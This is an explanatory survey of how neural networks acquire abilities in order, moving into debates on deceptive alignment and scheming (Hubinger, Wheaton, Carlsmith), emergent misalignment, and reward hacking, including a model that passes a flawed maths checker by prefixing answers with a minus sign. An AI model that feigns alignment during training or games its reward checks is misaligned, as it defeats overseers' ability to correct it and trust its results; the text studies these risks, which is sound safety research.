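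Researchers fitted a formula to the scores of small training runs on 12 benchmarks and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of school mathematics problems. But they left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing, because those scores were too noisy. The formula therefore describes how an ability improves once a model has it, and doesn't predict when it will appear.

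Forecasts can look further ahead by tracking something that changes before accuracy does. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question stays at zero until the right answer becomes the model's most probable answer, even if its probability has long been rising. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses smoother measures of this general kind, and tests whether the first 80,000 training steps can be used to forecast performance at step 1.4 million.

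The order in which models gain abilities may be predictable despite the disagreement over benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If that is right, and the loss falls steadily, then all models trained on a given data set must gain their abilities in the same order. Researchers could then use a small model to predict the order for a large one, down to the lowest loss that the small model reaches. The small model would provide no information about abilities that appear only at lower losses, which are the ones that developers of large models most want to forecast.

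### Order during reinforcement learning

All of these studies concern *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers usually train the model further, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can change benchmark scores substantially with the same pretraining compute. One important method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward.

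A simple calculation suggests that initial success rates matter much more in reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers a certain kind of question correctly, and let one adjustable number $z$ control it through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If training shows the model the correct answer, as pretraining does, gradient flow raises $z$ at the rate $1-p$. If training only rewards correct attempts, the rate is $p(1-p)$, because a model that almost never succeeds almost never gets a reward. The time needed to reach a 50 percent success rate is then:

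| Initial success rate | Shown the answer | Rewarded for success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

The rarest ability takes about two and a half times as long to learn as the most common one when training includes the answers, but 76 times as long when the model learns from rewards alone. Reinforcement learning should therefore first improve the model at tasks it already gets right fairly often, and developers can measure those success rates before training starts.

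This calculation treats each ability separately. In practice, learning one skill may raise the success rate on another, just as learning one term of a staircase function makes the next easier to learn. Many training methods also compare several attempts at the same question and rescale the rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. Even then, a simple right-or-wrong reward provides no useful signal on a question the model never answers correctly.

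### What the low-hanging-fruit prior itself predicts

The low-hanging-fruit prior is little help in predicting most of the order that Liu and colleagues found. It assigns no numbers, so it can't predict whether a model will learn plurals before capital cities. Researchers might be able to predict this with a theory based on frequency if they counted how often the training text uses each skill. The prior doesn't predict dates or benchmark scores either.

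The low-hanging-fruit prior predicts that if one circuit needs the output of another, the network will start building the other one first, provided that the slope of the loss leads towards it. Howe's results fit this prediction and also show why the data matter. Where the previous token was useful in itself, the previous-token head formed even in networks that could never learn induction. A developer who sees an easily learned part of an ability therefore shouldn't assume that the rest will follow.

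The prior also predicts that adding text in which an intermediate step is useful by itself will make the full ability appear sooner, even if the data requires the full ability no more often than before. A theory that ranks skills only by their frequency would predict no such change. Experiments with parities and staircase functions support the prior's prediction, but those tasks are far simpler than what a language model learns from ordinary text.

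## What does the order of learning imply for the goals a model acquires?

A language model that learns from human ratings can score well by telling people the truth or by telling them what they already believe. Both rules give the same answer to most questions, so the ratings don't determine which one the model learns. Cases like this led Vaintrob and Rimsky to study networks with two solutions to one task. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* predicts that a network will learn both rules, at least in part, if they are about equally hard. The flattering rule could then go unnoticed during training and determine the model's response later, when the two rules give different answers.

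### Removing unwanted solutions as they form

Vaintrob and Rimsky imagined a company training a very large network that is safe up to about the level of GPT-4. The company would keep checking for new ways of generalising and change the weights to disable each one as it appeared, as Vaintrob and Rimsky had done in small networks with Hessian steering. It would therefore disable the circuit for a deceptive strategy before that circuit grew strong enough to matter.

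The company would need a method that uses little compute, finds circuits without prior knowledge of what they do, and works partway through training. Vaintrob and Rimsky had made this kind of search work only on a fully trained modular-addition network, and their results on images were promising but inconclusive. They didn't expect this naive version of the plan to prevent misaligned goals.

A network can't get much beyond GPT-4 without forming new circuits, so the company would have to tell harmful circuits from useful ones instead of disabling every new one. Disabling a circuit also doesn't remove the gradient that led to it, so unless the data or the reward changes too, the network can learn the same circuit again, or a variant that the search misses.

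### Does a model understand its task before it has goals?

Their mentor, Hubinger, had argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that training tends to produce something worse than flattery, *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model has an aim of its own, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue that aim later. During training it behaves just like a model with the intended goal, so which of the two emerges depends on the inductive bias of training.

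Hubinger considers whether training is highly *path-dependent*, meaning that the result depends on which steps come first and how much each one improves performance. If it isn't, similar runs end at much the same solution, and only the properties of the finished model matter. As evidence for path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after further training on the same data. As evidence against it, he cites grokking and the close match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling.

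In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) objects that this evidence confuses whether training runs reach the same result with whether the order of learning affects that result. Random sampling would also give different results on different draws, so the differences between the BERT copies don't show that order matters. Grokking shows that runs can converge, but they might converge on an algorithm that only a step-by-step learner would reach.

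Hubinger's argument for the path-dependent case starts with an agent meant to collect a gold coin in a video game. In training the coin was always at the right-hand edge, so the agent learned to go right. That is a *proxy*, a goal that correlates with the intended one. More varied training exposes the error, but each correction to a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last, and early in training most of the improvement comes from learning how the world works. Hubinger therefore expects a model to understand what its trainers want before its own goal matches what they want. He describes this knowledge, which the model has but doesn't yet use, as low-hanging fruit.

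Gradient descent could correct the proxy case by case, or link the model's decisions to its concept of what the trainers want. Hubinger thinks both take many steps. He thinks it would take fewer to extend the existing goal from coins in the current *episode* (one training attempt) to coins at any time in the future. The model would then work out that cooperating now leads to more coins later, and would use everything it knows about the trainers' wishes to cooperate. From then on, its score would no longer depend on its goal, so training would stop correcting the goal.

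If the path training takes doesn't affect the final model, Hubinger reaches the same conclusion from simplicity. Almost any simple long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave as its trainers want during training, whereas an honest model has to encode the complicated goal they intended. The deceptive model needs extra reasoning each time it acts, which a speed prior would penalise, but he expects simplicity to outweigh this.

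Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, disputes the order of events, arguing that training starts with predicting text, which gives a model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically before it has significant goals. When goals do form, gradient descent only has to direct them at concepts the model already has. Wheaton assumes that later training includes examples where a proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, which should push the model toward the intended goal. A model can also misunderstand the intended goal without being deceptive, because if it pursues its own flawed idea of what the trainers want, it has no separate aim to hide.

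Wheaton also doubts the shortcut. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, and a goal that reaches slightly past the current episode gives a model no reason to wait for oversight to end. Such a goal competes with the current task, so gradient descent should push the model back toward short-term goals. Deception also requires both a long-term goal and the model's knowledge that it is in training. Since neither produces deception alone, Wheaton concludes that neither should develop for the sake of the other, and puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1 percent for AI powerful enough to transform society.

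The argument that each property is useless without the other is weaker than it looks. In the two-weight network $abx$, neither weight helps while the other is zero, yet training from small positive values increases both. Knowledge about training can also develop for unrelated reasons. Hubinger points out that a model that predicts machine-learning papers has to know how training works, and one that acts in the world needs some understanding of its own situation. Wheaton's point about time horizons is stronger. If a horizon slightly too short to motivate deception only lowers performance, training pushes the model away from deception, which is worse for Hubinger's shortcut than a plateau would be.

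### How close is a schemer?

Carlsmith uses the term *schemers* for deceptively aligned models that seek power. He agrees that it is a serious obstacle to turning another kind of model into a schemer that training changes models in small steps, but he can't rule out a gradual route because the space of possible models has so many dimensions. A long-term goal might also arise for another reason, such as training on long tasks, and only later give the model a reason to scheme. He adds that a model trained on text may already be close to understanding its own situation, which would leave developers little time to correct its goals before it does.

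If training can change a model's goal gradually, the outcome depends on which suitable goal is closest to its current one. So many goals would motivate scheming that one of them may well be close. But earlier training has pushed the model toward the intended goal. If the model collects round gold objects when it should collect gold coins, learning to ignore objects that aren't coins may be a smaller change than acquiring the goal of collecting round gold objects for all time.

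Carlsmith also considers models whose goals aren't stored in one place. Such a model would act on a tangle of habits and rules of thumb, mostly about the task at hand, and redirecting them all toward a distant aim would take many coordinated changes. The low-hanging-fruit prior predicts networks of roughly this kind, so it gives some reason to doubt Hubinger's shortcut, though it doesn't guarantee that the habits add up to what the trainers intended.

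Carlsmith estimates a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that developers train with standard methods. He guesses that the path training takes matters, and that this makes scheming more likely. A schemer's extra reasoning puts it at a disadvantage, so he expects other models to do better in a direct comparison. But if a model acquired a schemer's goal early, later training might not remove it.

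Hubinger and Wheaton both argue from what is easiest for gradient descent to learn, but they reach opposite conclusions. Researchers can't use the low-hanging-fruit prior to decide between them, because nobody has measured how easy it is to learn a goal such as honesty or approval. Vaintrob and Rimsky's experiments compared digits with patterns, and one circle of numbers with another, rather than goals. Researchers also can't calculate a leap for honesty, because that requires a formula for the target and none exists. Carlsmith's "nearest" goal roughly means the one SGD would move to, which makes it as circular as calling an image easy because networks learn it early.

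### Broad and narrow misbehaviour

*Emergent misalignment*, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a language model misbehave on unrelated questions, comes closer to a test. A dataset of risky financial advice fits two rules: give bad advice about money, and give bad advice about everything. Models often learn something like the broad rule. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery was published had not expected this.

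*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is much easier to achieve than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how easily a model learns something like a goal. It doesn't establish that models learn the general rule first, because in grokking they learn the more efficient circuit last.

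Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or cycled. A run with a lower training loss and better behaviour elsewhere than another run would have suggested a separate, narrower solution. Such differences became small as they scored more answers. In most of their experiments, with various models and data sets, broad misbehaviour increased as the loss on the narrow data fell.

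Gradient descent may learn the broad rule because it is the easiest to reach from a model that can already recognize bad advice. A simplicity prior also predicts the broad rule, because a rule without exceptions is shorter. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish the low-hanging-fruit prior from a simplicity prior.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from learning a bad rule. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misbehaviour than training on the most upvoted ones, but both caused some, so part of the effect may be the loss of earlier safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same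 answers.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misbehave, recover and misbehave again. So a bad disposition doesn't necessarily lock in. This doesn't test Hubinger's claim about lock-in, which applies only to models that comply with training in order to keep their goals.

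### Reward hacking as the easy solution

In *reward hacking*, a model earns its reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately built such flaws into training. In one mathematics task, the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number, and a model learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of its result. Wang and colleagues observe that models hack when the loophole is easier than the task.

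Wheaton's estimate leaves out models that pursue reward directly. An early understanding of the intended goal also offers little protection in these models, because the wrong behaviour gets more reward.

The earlier calculation for reinforcement learning extends to this case. Suppose a model solves a problem properly with probability $c$, hacks it with probability $h$, and otherwise gets no reward. If one adjustable number controls each of the three outcomes and training follows the slope of the average reward, then

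$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{c} = (h-c)(1-h-c).$$

The more common rewarded behaviour increases its lead over the other, and the change slows to a halt as nearly every attempt earns the reward. For example, a model might at first hack in 1 percent of attempts on each of two problems, while properly solving the easy one in 30 percent of attempts and the hard one in 0.1 percent. By the time 90 percent of attempts earn a reward, hacks make up 0.7 percent of attempts on the easy problem and almost 90 percent on the hard one.

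Experiments on programming tasks fit this pattern. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier training problems slowed reward hacking and lowered its final rate. Extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps made no significant difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the hacking.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The same starting model could reach it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems.

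Their simulator gives each problem its own probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or anything else, and estimates from earlier runs how attempts at one problem affect behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight new set-ups of the larger one. The average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for predictions from five real runs of each set-up.

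Deng and colleagues also found that putting easy problems first made hacking worse. The calculation above can't explain this because it treats each problem separately. The result is also surprising, since practice on easy problems might have been expected to make proper solutions to hard ones more common. Using the simulator to reorder the same problems, they found training plans that ran 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over.

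These results show how often small models hack, but models with different goals can hack at the same rate. A model that exploits a faulty test may have learned a habit it uses only on programming problems, or it may have learned to seek reward wherever it can. Deng and colleagues cite work suggesting that hacking in training may lead to harmful actions after deployment. But finding out which of the two a model has learned would require tests outside the training tasks. Neither the simulator nor the low-hanging-fruit prior predicts which a much stronger model would learn first.
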